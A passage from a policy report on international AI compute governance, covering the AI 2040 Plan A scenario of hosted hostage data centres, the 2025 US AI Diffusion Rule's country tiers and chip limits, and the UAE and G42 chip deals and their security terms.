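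Alexander does not think the other countries' consent is strictly necessary, because "no other country really has the ability to do much with AI". He adds that the companies and factories that make the chips are all in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". The first claim is reasonable if it means training the world's best model, but it is weaker for a regime meant to prevent dangerous training runs anywhere, because one per cent of today's chips is enough for a very large run.

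The scenario's second claim, that worldwide participation would be "surprisingly easy", is weaker still. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands control essential parts of the supply chain, and Friedman expects them to bargain over access to technology, exemptions, security guarantees and their share of the profits. Host governments and cloud providers would do the same. In his view, the scenario assumes that these conflicts won't arise.

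### Why China's data centres would go to Canada

Counting chips lets each side detect cheating by the other, but it does not stop a government from openly leaving the agreement. Plan A addresses this by putting the newest data centres where their owners cannot defend them. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes a passage in which the United States and China agree to build in "the third-party countries least secure against their rival's military intervention". China builds its new data centres in Canada, and the United States builds its own in Mongolia.

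If the deal breaks down, the United States and Canada move at once to take over the Chinese sites, and China triggers a self-destruct mechanism rather than hand over its chips. The United States does the same in Mongolia when China moves in. Both sides lose the compute that would have let them race ahead, and neither has had to strike the other's homeland. AI 2040: Plan A calls this "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", after the nuclear doctrine.

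The arrangement covers only new data centres, so it works only if new chips soon provide more compute than old ones, as they do in the scenario. The caps on different kinds of AI use run as high as 100 billion H100-equivalents, nearly 6,000 times the number in the world today. The chips already in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be a tiny fraction of that.

Other researchers have criticised the rapid building more directly than any other part of the plan. Tom Davidson calls the extra chips "dry tinder", because a government could use them to build more capable AI as soon as the rules broke down. Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's authors, accepts in a supplement that building is a good idea only if fast growth in compute brings large benefits, verification is reliable, and the destruction mechanism is reliable. If the destruction mechanism fails, whoever takes a site gets working chips. That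 would be the United States and Canada for sites in Canada, and China for sites in Mongolia.

### What a host gains and risks

The plan offers Canada and Mongolia money, jobs and "a share in the new AI economy". If the 100 billion cap were reached, a host with one per cent of the world's chips would have almost 60 times as many as exist in the whole world today, and those chips and the power stations to run them could transform a small economy.

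Some countries could earn a good part of this without any deal. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranks countries as places to build data centres and finds that construction speed matters most. Doubling electricity prices would cost an American facility less than a one-year delay would. The United Arab Emirates ranks first and India fifth, with Canada between them. India would rise to second if it could build a year faster. A country in this position can get foreign data centres on ordinary commercial terms, so a treaty would have to offer it more than that to make up for the extra danger.

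Three dangers are specific to hosting under Plan A:

- The host's territory is where the first troops arrive if the deal fails. Friedman argues that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient geography and not as sovereign governments. He also doubts that exposed data centres would keep the peace. Nuclear deterrence rests on weapons that survive a first strike, whereas a data centre in Mongolia would be a valuable hostage, and a false alarm could tempt one side to seize it or the other to destroy it.
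- The income may not last. If the authors' 48 per cent risk were spread evenly over ten years, it would come to a little over 6 per cent a year, and a host promised ten annual payments could expect to collect about seven. (The 48 per cent includes serious impairment as well as collapse, so the true figure may be better than that.) After a collapse the host would be left with power stations and no customer.
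- Nobody can protect the host properly. Mongolia would want a guarantee against a Chinese invasion, but a guarantee strong enough to keep Chinese troops out would also keep the American chips safe, and then they would no longer be hostages.

The seizures would affect the two hosts very differently. The army entering Canada would belong to its closest ally, and in the passage Canada takes part in the seizure. Canada would risk Chinese retaliation but not occupation by an enemy. Mongolia would have to either help China seize American property or watch China do it.

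Canada might understandably agree if Washington asked and China paid. Mongolia has less reason to, though the money might be enough if it thinks it is already so exposed to China that hosting would add little danger. The passage gives no indication that either country could refuse, and it does not describe what the two powers would do if one did.

### Where Russia, India and the Gulf would fit

The passage names only Canada and Mongolia as hosts. Alexander's account, the summary and the critical essays give no separate role to Russia, India, the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Qatar. In Alexander's version, these countries would be among those that join later as observers.

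Under the rule for choosing hosts, American chips should go somewhere China could take over quickly, and Chinese chips somewhere the United States could. India and Russia would be poor hosts because they have nuclear weapons and large armies, so neither China nor the United States could count on seizing a data centre there. The same difficulty would make both countries safe havens.

The Gulf states fit better, but only as hosts for Chinese chips, and their governments have been trying to attract American ones. The United States has military bases there, so American chips in Abu Dhabi would be too well defended to serve as hostages, and only Chinese chips would meet the rule. The Gulf governments also know the physical risk already, since data centres there have come under attack without any treaty to trigger it.

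Russia would have some influence even without hosting data centres or signing any agreement. Mongolia borders only Russia and China, so American servers and engineers could reach it only through or over one of the two. If relations with China were bad enough to endanger the deal, the United States would depend on Russia to reach its data centres there.

### An agreement or a channel for force

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that AI 2040 lacks the main thing agreements provide, a procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, the world bans a training practice when most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", think it unsafe. In the 2031 example, that means two presidents threatening each other on the phone. The World Trade Organization's dispute system, by contrast, is supposed to produce results that raw power would not. The critique concludes that without such a procedure,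 Plan A only lets the two powers use force with better information.

In the same post, the critic doubts that the gap is an accident. The United States and China are each likely to reject any rule the other would accept. Giving other countries a real vote would break the tie, but then either one could be outvoted, and the critic expects China in particular to object to that.

This objection is stronger for a third state than for the US or China, which can at least threaten each other. An observer's companies could be bound by a ban it had argued against, and a host's territory could be at the centre of a dispute it had no vote on. MIRI's November draft also shuts other countries out, but it specifies who may veto what, so a government considering it would at least know how little power it was getting.

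One of the plan's authors answered that the group had debated how much structure to impose and settled on very little, and that it would gladly adopt a better institution than power politics if anyone had one. Until then, the author argued, public research and mutual vulnerability would still improve on the present, when governments often do not know what is being trained. The author also expects Plan A to leave frontier AI in the hands of more companies in more countries. Later, under the same post, a defender of the plan added that a consortium of several governments, some of them democratic, is much less bad than a single global dictator.

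The critic still objected that leaders would be putting their economies at the mercy of their main rival, which might use that power over something unrelated to AI safety. Nuclear deterrence also has a clear signal, because radar can show that missiles are in the air. Here the signal would be a panel of experts, who often disagree, deciding that a research result looked dangerous. This second problem is more worrying for a host country, because it is harder to prepare for an invasion that follows a disputed reading of a research paper than for one that follows a missile launch.

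The reply in *AI 2040: Plan A* is convincing compared with no agreement at all, but does little to explain why a third state would sign. However, a country that supplied the consortium with electricity, capital or memory chips would have more clout than one that supplied nothing, so the Gulf states might do better under this loose arrangement than under formal voting, where each would have one vote among many.

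### Hidden chips outside the deal

The estimate of what could stay hidden is about China. The essay *What Plan A Cannot Verify* describes a covert Chinese programme underneath a hydroelectric dam as the worst case examined, and says it would probably fail. A country outside the agreement could keep its chips in an ordinary building instead, and chips diverted from elsewhere could accumulate there.

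The median estimate for a covert project's compute, before any of it is detected, is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At 40 per cent utilisation, these chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two days. Few outsiders could assemble that many. But a state that already had a large legal stock of chips, and either stayed out of the agreement or left before the audits reached it, might not need to smuggle any.

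Plan A would help a state outside the agreement in one respect, because Total Research Transparency would let it freely read the algorithms of every frontier company. MIRI's draft would instead ban publication of the relevant research.

A reply to worries about covert projects, made on the plan's behalf in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, also applies to some extent to data centres in third countries. The argument is that algorithms spread to covert projects and compute does not. The plan therefore restricts new algorithms heavily and lets the number of chips grow, so that the supervised countries' lead rests on compute, which outsiders cannot copy. If the total did reach 100 billion H100-equivalents, a hidden project with 1.5 million would have 0.0015 per cent of it, and would matter much less than it would under a complete halt.

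The argument works if what matters is how far behind the outsider is, but not if some fixed amount of compute is enough to build a superintelligence, because then the size of everyone else's stock is irrelevant. A commenter in the same discussion argues for the second possibility. He reasons that if a human brain runs on about 10^15 operations a second, a covert project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents could run more than a million simulated brains, or far fewer at very high speed. The brain comparison is speculative, and the estimate of more than a decade in AI 2040: Plan A implies that hidden compute on this scale would be too little for a quick success. AI 2040: Plan A also says that members of its team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

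The other difficulty is enforcement. Within the deal, an unexplained cluster triggers a dispute between two governments that hold each other's data centres hostage. A country outside the deal has no data centres in Canada or Mongolia to lose, so that threat would not deter it, and the United States and China would have to rely on export controls, sanctions or force.

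## The US AI Diffusion Rule of 2025: chip limits for most of the world

MIRI and the AI Futures Project would both rely on export controls to deal with countries outside the agreements they propose. In January 2025 the United States tried to apply such controls to the whole world, the closest any government has come to a worldwide compute regime. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy and where companies could train the largest models. Other governments had no vote on the rule, which relied entirely on the position of American firms in the chip supply chain.

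BIS issued the rule in the last days of the Biden administration. It took effect on 13 January, but companies had until 15 May to comply. BIS argued in the preamble, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), that advanced models could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It also expected large economic and social benefits if vetted organisations ran the models under secure conditions.

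The rule, archived in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to any country, with several exemptions. The requirement also covered chips made abroad with American technology or equipment, such as those TSMC made in Taiwan.

### Three groups of countries

The rule sorted the world into three groups:

- **Allies.** Eighteen partners of the United States could buy as many chips as they wanted: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and eleven countries in continental Europe and Ireland.
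- **The embargoed group.** BIS would presume that it should refuse any application from Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The law firm Perkins Coie lists about two dozen such countries, including China, Iran and Russia.
- **The middle group.** Every other country could buy chips up to a limit. The UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and India all fell here.

The middle group was very mixed. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that it included India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland as well as Yemen. CSIS suggests that the Gulf states were in this group because they are outside Western intelligence-sharing, and India because of its history of non-alignment. The group also included Poland and the Baltic states, all NATO members, possibly because BIS doubted that they would police re-exports strictly enough.

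A company's nationality mattered as well as its location. BIS would treat a Chinese-owned firm in Dubai as Chinese. An Indian company that opened a data centre in Germany could not use the exemption for allied buyers.

### How many chips each route allowed

BIS set the limits in total processing performance, the unit it also uses in its current controls. An H100 has a total processing performance of about 15,800, so dividing a limit by 15,800 converts it to H100-equivalents.

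Each middle-group country could receive chips totalling 790 million units of processing performance between 2025 and 2027, equivalent to 50,000 H100s. BIS would apply a presumption of approval to licence applications below that limit and refuse those above it. Chips delivered before 2025 did not count towards the limit. BIS could raise a country's limit by up to 100 per cent if its government gave the United States security assurances.

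Small orders needed no licence, and CSIS notes that they did not count towards the country's limit. One buyer could receive up to 26.9 million units of processing performance a year, about 1,700 H100-equivalents. All companies with the same ultimate parent shared one allowance.

Approved operators, which BIS calls validated end users, could obtain far more chips. A "national" approval covered one company in one country, and the company's ceiling rose every quarter, from 40,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2025 to 100,000 by the end of that year, 270,000 by the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. These chips did not count towards the country's limit either.

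Only companies based in the United States or an allied country could get a "universal" approval, which let them build in any country outside the embargoed group. They could put at most 25 per cent of their AI computing power outside the allied countries and at most 7 per cent in any one middle-group country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

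The table shows what one middle-group state could have had by the end of 2027 under each route. The figures in the last column are for a single cluster containing all the chips and running at 40 per cent utilisation. The figures for the American company are based on assumed worldwide holdings of 2.4 million H100-equivalents, roughly the average for the five largest owners at the end of 2025.

| Route | Limit in processing performance | H100-equivalents | Time for a run of 10^26 FLOP |
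|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders by one buyer over three years | 80.7 million | 5,100 | 19 months |
| Ordinary licences, whole country | 790 million | 50,000 | 58 days |
| Ordinary licences, with a government agreement | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 29 days |
| One nationally approved operator | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | 9 days |
| One universally approved American company | 7% of its total | about 170,000 | 17 days |

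A state that signed an agreement and had one approved operator could therefore have reached 420,000 H100-equivalents, about 2.5 per cent of the world's AI compute today, plus whatever American companies installed. The rule was much looser for a rich and cooperative government than it appears from the 50,000 figure.

CSIS argues that the limits would shrink as chips improved, because 50,000 H100s are equal in computing power to only about 13,200 of Nvidia's later GB300s. The number of chips allowed would fall, but the total computing power would stay the same. A country under a fixed limit would still fall further behind each year if other countries' stocks kept growing.

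The small-order exemption was the weakest part of the scheme. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) warned that a company could collect large numbers of chips through several shell organisations, and proposed cutting the allowance to about 300 H100-equivalents. Even one year's allowance of 1,700 could finish a training run at MIRI's low limit of 10^24 FLOP in 17 days.

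### What an approved operator had to accept

An approved operator had to meet 19 conditions, several of which resemble what a compute treaty would ask of a data centre. It had to:

- report every six months how many advanced chips it had and where they were, and open its records to BIS, with visits to the site;
- show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from China or other embargoed countries, and tell BIS about joint ventures with companies based there;
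- meet the security standard that the US government sets for cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data, with an outside assessor certifying compliance each year;
- guard the site around the clock or install intrusion detection with a 15-minute response time, and have no windows in the server areas;
- keep out staff who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country;
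- prevent anyone from using the chips for censorship or unlawful surveillance.

A company applying for national approval also had to give BIS a list of its customers and explain how it would prove that the chips were still in the country. One method the rule gave as an example was timing how long signals took to travel between the chips and secure servers nearby. This check is much cheaper than the meters and cameras in MIRI's draft, but it shows only where a chip is, not what it is computing.

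The rule required operators to have procedures to stop anyone seizing the chips, whereas Plan A would have the two powers choose sites because a rival could seize them.

The rule was inconsistent on whether the host government had to be involved. One paragraph made an arrangement between that government and Washington a condition of national approval, while under another the United States merely might seek assurances first. If either government later ended such an arrangement, BIS could withdraw the approval, so a company that had met all its obligations could still lose its supply of chips because of a diplomatic dispute.

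### Controls on trained models

BIS also required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models, and by default would refuse one for any recipient based outside the allied countries. Without this requirement, a company could have trained a model in an allied country and sent the weights abroad, which would have weakened the chip limits.

The control applied to models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, according to CSIS, a hundred times the threshold in MIRI's proposed ban. It covered models trained abroad on American-controlled chips, but not published models that anyone could download. The threshold would rise if the best published model became more capable than one trained with 10^26 FLOP, because BIS did not want to control models weaker than those already free to download.

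Approved operators needed permission to train a model above the threshold outside the allied countries or for a customer based outside them. Allied buyers of large numbers of chips had to promise not to rent them out for such training, and BIS warned cloud companies to ask foreign customers what they planned to do with a finished model. An Emirati company could have rented American chips to run existing models but would have needed permission to train a frontier one. MIRI's draft, by contrast, would leave outsiders free to rent monitored chips.

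CSIS describes the rule's purpose as keeping middle-group countries at least a generation behind the frontier. The chip limits alone would not have ensured that. A country that put its whole basic allocation of 50,000 H100-equivalents into one cluster could have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP in two months, and the training ban was a condition for approved operators, not for every buyer with an ordinary licence. The model's weights would still have needed a licence to leave the country, unless their owner published them.

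### What the rule meant for the middle group

The rule affected the Gulf states and India in opposite ways. The Gulf states had needed a licence for every advanced chip since 2023, so an allocation with a presumption of approval was an improvement. CSIS expected the UAE to welcome the clarity and thought it well placed to win approval for a national operator. Khazna, the data-centre company of the Emirati AI group G42, planned 406 megawatts across 13 campuses. At roughly one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, that is enough power for about 406,000 H100-equivalents, just under the 420,000 available with an agreement and one approved operator.

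India had faced no such limits before, and CSIS ranked it the second-hardest-hit country, after Malaysia. The Indian conglomerate Reliance had announced a three-gigawatt campus at Jamnagar, which would hold about 3 million H100-equivalents at the same ratio of chips to power. India's basic allocation would have filled less than 2 per cent of the campus. An agreement and an approved operator would have raised that to about 14 per cent. American cloud companies, which run much of India's AI infrastructure, could have supplied some of the rest, but they would have owned the chips.

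India and Israel complained that the United States had left them out of the allied group, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Their objection was partly about status, because the rule offered no way to move up from the middle group. A government could sign an agreement, cut its companies' ties with Chinese suppliers and double its allocation, but it still could not join the allied group. Carnegie recommended saying openly that countries could move up, which would have required little of the United States and given governments a stronger reason to cooperate.

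For Russia almost nothing changed. It was already under an arms embargo, and BIS refused it chips before and after.

### The case for rationing

The main argument for a worldwide rule was that smugglers go where controls are weakest. The United States restricted sales to the Gulf and Central Asia in 2023, partly to stop chips reaching China, and smuggling then appeared in South-East Asia. Carnegie predicted in May 2025 that new controls there would shift smuggling again, perhaps to India or Latin America. BIS added Brazil and other countries to its controls in November 2026. Limiting every middle-group country at once would have left fewer spare chips anywhere for smugglers to divert.

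A second aim was to keep the training of the most powerful models where the United States and its allies could protect them. Without limits, American companies might build their largest clusters in the Gulf, where power is cheap and subsidies are generous.

The scheme also let governments bargain for more chips by accepting security terms, and American cloud companies could still serve their markets. Carnegie considered this basic structure sound and wanted to keep it, but with a larger allied group, a higher limit for India and no 7 per cent limit per country.

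### The case against it

Critics argued that the rule would push buyers towards China, but China had little to sell them in the short run. CSIS put Huawei's chips one to two generations behind Nvidia's. It also cited a projection that China would make 1.8 million units of its two main AI chips by the end of 2025, when American companies would have 14.3 million faster processors in the United States alone.

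CSIS worried more about slower changes. Countries that could not train frontier models might build on Chinese models, which developers can download without a licence, and later pool their money to design their own cheaper chips. CSIS also thought that telling a country it is unlikely to lead in AI is very different from forbidding it to try. Governments that had accepted American controls on China might start to see themselves as the next target.

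The delays could also have hurt governments that wanted sovereign compute. Four American departments would review each national applicant, and owners of half-empty data centres would still have to repay their loans during the review. CSIS expected many owners to give up waiting and lease their buildings to American cloud companies, which could move in sooner. The state would then not control the data centre on its territory.

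This was a disadvantage for Abu Dhabi or Delhi and an advantage for Washington, which would rather have an American company control the chips. A treaty would have to win over governments with the opposite preference.

### Withdrawal before anyone had to comply

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. It called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", as Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reports, and promised a simpler one. CSIS had predicted that the Trump administration would probably keep the rule and expand it.

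Nvidia had opposed the rule from the start and praised the decision to rescind it, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The company would have lost sales under the limits.

In the same announcement, BIS warned that using advanced Chinese chips, including some of Huawei's Ascend models, could violate American export controls and lead to fines or prison, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. So the United States stopped rationing its own chips while making it riskier to buy Chinese ones, which critics of the rule had feared buyers would turn to.

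The rule was not formally repealed during the next 18 months. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in force and that companies that ignored it faced some risk, because the government has five years to bring a case.

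The suspension also created confusion about Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that sales to these subsidiaries still needed a licence wherever they were located, a requirement dating from 2023, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that wants stronger controls, took the guidance as a sign that American firms had sold chips to such subsidiaries illicitly. It blamed the Commerce Department for suspending part of the controls on Chinese firms when it dropped the Diffusion Rule. BIS maintained that the 2023 requirement had applied throughout, but a seller could easily have misread the suspension.

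The November 2026 rule finally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. According to Morrison Foerster, it kept the provision that extends American jurisdiction to foreign-made advanced chips bound for any country. A later administration that wanted worldwide limits would already have that legal basis.

### Separate deals and a second draft

The administration replaced the common limits with separate agreements. The first important ones were with Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which both agreed to invest in the United States as part of deals for American chips. In October 2025 the Commerce Department also launched a programme to promote exports of complete AI packages, from chips to software, according to the law firm Steptoe.

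Carnegie had warned against relying on country-by-country deals alone. They could give the United States more influence from its chips, but each negotiation takes time that officials do not have. The Biden administration needed months to help broker one agreement between Microsoft and G42, and never reached a wider one with the Emirati government.

Early in 2026 the Commerce Department tried to write a general rule after all. On 26 February a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" reached the White House budget office for review. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026), a blog post, identified it as a continuation of the Diffusion Rule's rulemaking under a new title. Eastland's *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits* (2026), published by Bloomberg, reported that the draft would have required American approval for chip exports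 anywhere in the world. Officials would have judged each case on how much computing power the buyer wanted and whether the two governments had an agreement.

CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* reports the thresholds from a document that Reuters saw. Foreign firms that wanted up to 100,000 chips would need assurances from their government. For 200,000 or more, the United States might require the foreign country to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees.

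These figures counted chips rather than computing power. If the buyer chose GB300s, 100,000 of them would have the computing power of about 380,000 H100s by CSIS's conversion, more than the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a nationally approved operator in 2027.

The department withdrew the draft on 13 March, 15 days after the review began. An official called all the reported discussions preliminary, and a former official told Reuters that the administration was probably divided over how to combine AI supremacy with national security. Commerce had already said it would not return to the Diffusion Rule and was discussing how to formalise the approach it had taken with Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

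A government that spent early 2025 removing Chinese equipment to qualify for approval would have met conditions that the United States never enforced, while one that waited lost little and could then negotiate for itself. Under the Diffusion Rule, a state could get more chips mainly by accepting security terms and distancing itself from China. The 2026 draft would also have counted investment in the United States, which does not help anyone check what a foreign cluster is training.

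## The United Arab Emirates: chips in exchange for security terms

The American arrangement with the United Arab Emirates has gone furthest of the separate deals that replaced the Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerns one buyer, G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group that builds data centres, rents out computing power and develops AI models. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the country's president, chairs the group. G42 has state backing, a cloud division called Core42, and shareholders that include Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake.

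Since 2023, G42 has accepted a series of American conditions and received more chips in return. The conditions show what a swing actor will accept to get compute, although Washington wrote them to keep chips away from China, not to limit training.

### G42 gives up its Chinese partners

G42 used to work with both China and the United States. It ran Huawei equipment, and its investment fund held shares in Chinese companies, including ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. These ties became a problem in 2023, when the United States began to require a licence for every advanced chip sent to the Gulf. That December, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. By February 2024 the fund had sold its Chinese holdings.

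In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined the board. G42 agreed to run its services on Microsoft's cloud, and the two companies gave security assurances to the US and UAE governments. The Biden administration had spent months helping to broker the agreement.

G42 made its concessions before it had many American chips in return. When Core42 announced the first of several Nvidia deployments in October 2024, its executive Talal Al Kaissi told The National (2024) that the company had "invested heavily" for eight to 12 months to prepare facilities that the US government could trust. Some of these concessions are easier to check than others. An inspector can look for Huawei equipment in a server room, but would struggle to establish that G42 no longer has any useful relationship with a Chinese company.

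### The 2025 campus and the first licences

During Donald Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments announced a data-centre campus there with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. G42 would build it and American companies would run much of it. Under a preliminary agreement that Reuters reported at the time, the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. The UAE also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE.

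The Commerce Department did not approve the first chip shipments under the deal until October 2025, and then only for American operators. G42 was still negotiating, and a company spokesperson cited its "gold-standard" protections against diversion to China, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*.

G42's own approval came on 19 November, when the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000" GB300s, Nvidia's most advanced chip at the time. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the figure is for each company or for both together, and the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) repeats the ambiguity. The usual reading is 35,000 each, which the calculations below use.

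### What 35,000 GB300s could train

By CSIS's conversion, one GB300 is worth about 3.8 H100s, so 35,000 are worth about 133,000. Suppose that G42 linked all of them in one cluster and kept them at 40 per cent utilisation, the figure that the earlier tables use. They would perform

133,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 5.3 × 10^19 operations a second.

A run of 10^24 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training, would take a little over five hours. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 22 days.

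This may overstate the GB300's performance, because the American measure of processing performance gives a high score for speed on very low-precision numbers, which developers do not use for every part of training. The second row of the table therefore assumes that a GB300 is equivalent to only 2.5 H100s. The last two rows apply CSIS's ratio to the annual quotas in the May 2025 deal.

| Chips in one cluster | H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
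|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 GB300s | 133,000 | 5 hours | 22 days |
| 35,000 GB300s, at the lower ratio | 87,500 | 8 hours | 33 days |
| 100,000 GB300s (G42's share for one year) | 379,000 | under 2 hours | 8 days |
| 500,000 GB300s (whole quota for one year) | 1.9 million | 22 minutes | 1½ days |

The November authorisation alone gave G42 more than the 100,000 H100-equivalents that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed it at the end of 2025. G42's planned share of one year's campus quota would have come close to the 420,000 that the whole country could have reached under the rule by the end of 2027.

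The quota is an upper limit, and G42 has to pay for the chips, power them and find customers. In its statement on the approval, G42 describes the campus mainly as a place to run models for customers in the wider region. But the same chips can also train models, and a company that serves customers for most of the year could still set its cluster aside for a three-week training run.

### What the security terms require

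American law keeps individual export licences confidential, so the public has only summaries of what G42 agreed to. The Commerce Department announced that the approvals were conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and that BIS was "engaging with the companies" about them. Its announcement does not disclose what G42 must report, how often, or what would happen after a breach.

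G42 says it will keep the chips in a "Regulated Technology Environment", a set of secured data centres and procedures that it developed with guidance from both governments. It lists physical and digital access controls, staff screening, strict authorisation and continuous monitoring, and describes them as consistent with the principles of NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security measures for federal computer systems.

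These measures resemble the conditions in the Diffusion Rule, but there is less public evidence that G42 meets them. Neither the Commerce Department's statement nor the July 2026 rule, which later freed G42 from licensing, mentions the yearly outside assessment that the Diffusion Rule required. Consistency with a standard's principles is also a weaker claim than certification against it.

G42 has promised to go further. According to Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*, the group plans to build location checks and cryptographic tracking into its infrastructure to get a continuous view of how the chips are used, which it calls a "common operating picture". Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said the approach could be "unprecedented". G42 presented it as a contribution to Pax Silica, an American-led grouping on chip supply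 chains, but it was still a project, according to Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica*.

The common operating picture was probably still a proposal in spring 2026. After officials from both countries met on 26 March, the State Department said G42 had an environment that was "already operational", but that G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the common operating picture (Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026)). At the same meeting, the United States tied continued access to chips to "demonstrable security compliance", but did not publicly explain how compliance would be demonstrated.

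#### Customers and Chinese users

Until late 2026, any limit on Chinese customers came almost entirely from these private terms, because BIS had not treated renting out computing power as an export. The law firm Wiley traces that position to advice from 2009 (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). What G42's licence required about Chinese customers is not public.

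The November 2026 rule on remote access put part of the answer into public law. Its limit of about 750 H100-equivalents for a Chinese customer, or 200 GB300s, applies to the UAE's data centres too. Several details close obvious ways round it:

- Data centres that pool their capacity count as one, so an operator cannot split a Chinese customer between sites, as Holland & Knight point out.
- The limit also covers a customer from elsewhere who is training a model on behalf of a Chinese company.
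- An exporter must obtain records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the operator refuses, the exporter has to resolve the doubt before shipping, according to The National Law Review.
- An operator that already served such customers above the limit has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

An operator can still serve Chinese companies without a licence if it supplies computing power only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a user sees. It must file a report with BIS to claim this exemption.

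#### Who checks

BIS is responsible for checking compliance and keeps an export control officer in the UAE. Exporters such as Nvidia check customer records, G42 monitors its own sites, and the Emirati authorities enforce the country's own trade controls. Nobody has published an inspection report, the number of visits or a list of customers, so outsiders have to rely on assurances from the governments and the company that benefit from the system.

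That is normal for export controls, which need to satisfy only the government that issues the licence. It would not be enough for a treaty with China, whose officials would want their own evidence.

### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 the United States stopped treating the UAE as a country of concern for most controlled goods. In *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), BIS removed the UAE from two lists of countries of concern, one for chemical and biological weapons and one for missiles, and added it to Country Group A:5, the list of close partners that qualify for the most generous licence exemptions.

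BIS gave mostly military and commercial reasons. It cited the UAE's help to the United States in the 2026 war with Iran, its designation as a "Major Defense Partner" in 2024, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. BIS also credited the UAE with a serious system of trade controls, but placed it in A:5 although it does not belong to the four multilateral export-control groups whose members are listed in the neighbouring columns.

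Other countries in A:5 can generally buy advanced AI chips without a licence. BIS kept the licence requirement for the UAE despite its promotion to the group, and then exempted named buyers.

| Buyer in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | Sensitive goods under the main A:5 exemption | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence needed | No | 6 April 2027 |
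| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence needed | Yes | None |
| MGX, a state-backed investment fund | Licence needed, with a promise of favourable review | Only if BIS approves it | Not applicable |
| Everyone else, including other state-owned companies | Licence needed | Only if BIS approves them | Not applicable |

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the approved list. It sets no limit on the number of chips, so G42 is no longer limited to 35,000. The rule also contains no reporting or audit terms for G42. The conditions on G42's earlier licences presumably still apply to the chips it bought under them. Whether they also cover chips that arrive without a licence depends on unpublished agreements between the two governments.

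By contrast, Al Kaissi, now chief executive of Core42, told Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, that the change would strengthen AI security and that some of the commentary on it was inaccurate. If the Regulated Technology Environment works as G42 describes, he could be right in practice, because the safeguards would be built into the buildings rather than depend on the paperwork for each shipment. But the text of the rule does not require G42 to keep them.

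BIS noted that its approval does not override the separate controls on what buyers do with chips and for whom. Those controls include the November restriction on remote access, so it still binds G42 even though G42 needs no licence to buy. The UAE also has more to lose than before. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) listed downgrading a country's export status among the penalties for governments that tolerate evasion, only four months after the UAE gained its new status.

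The November rule also left the UAE with lighter reporting duties than South-East Asia. To ship chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, an American company must file monthly reports on the buyers, end users, quantity and computing power. The July rule does not require these reports for the same company's data centre in Abu Dhabi.

### The clause that would make G42 American

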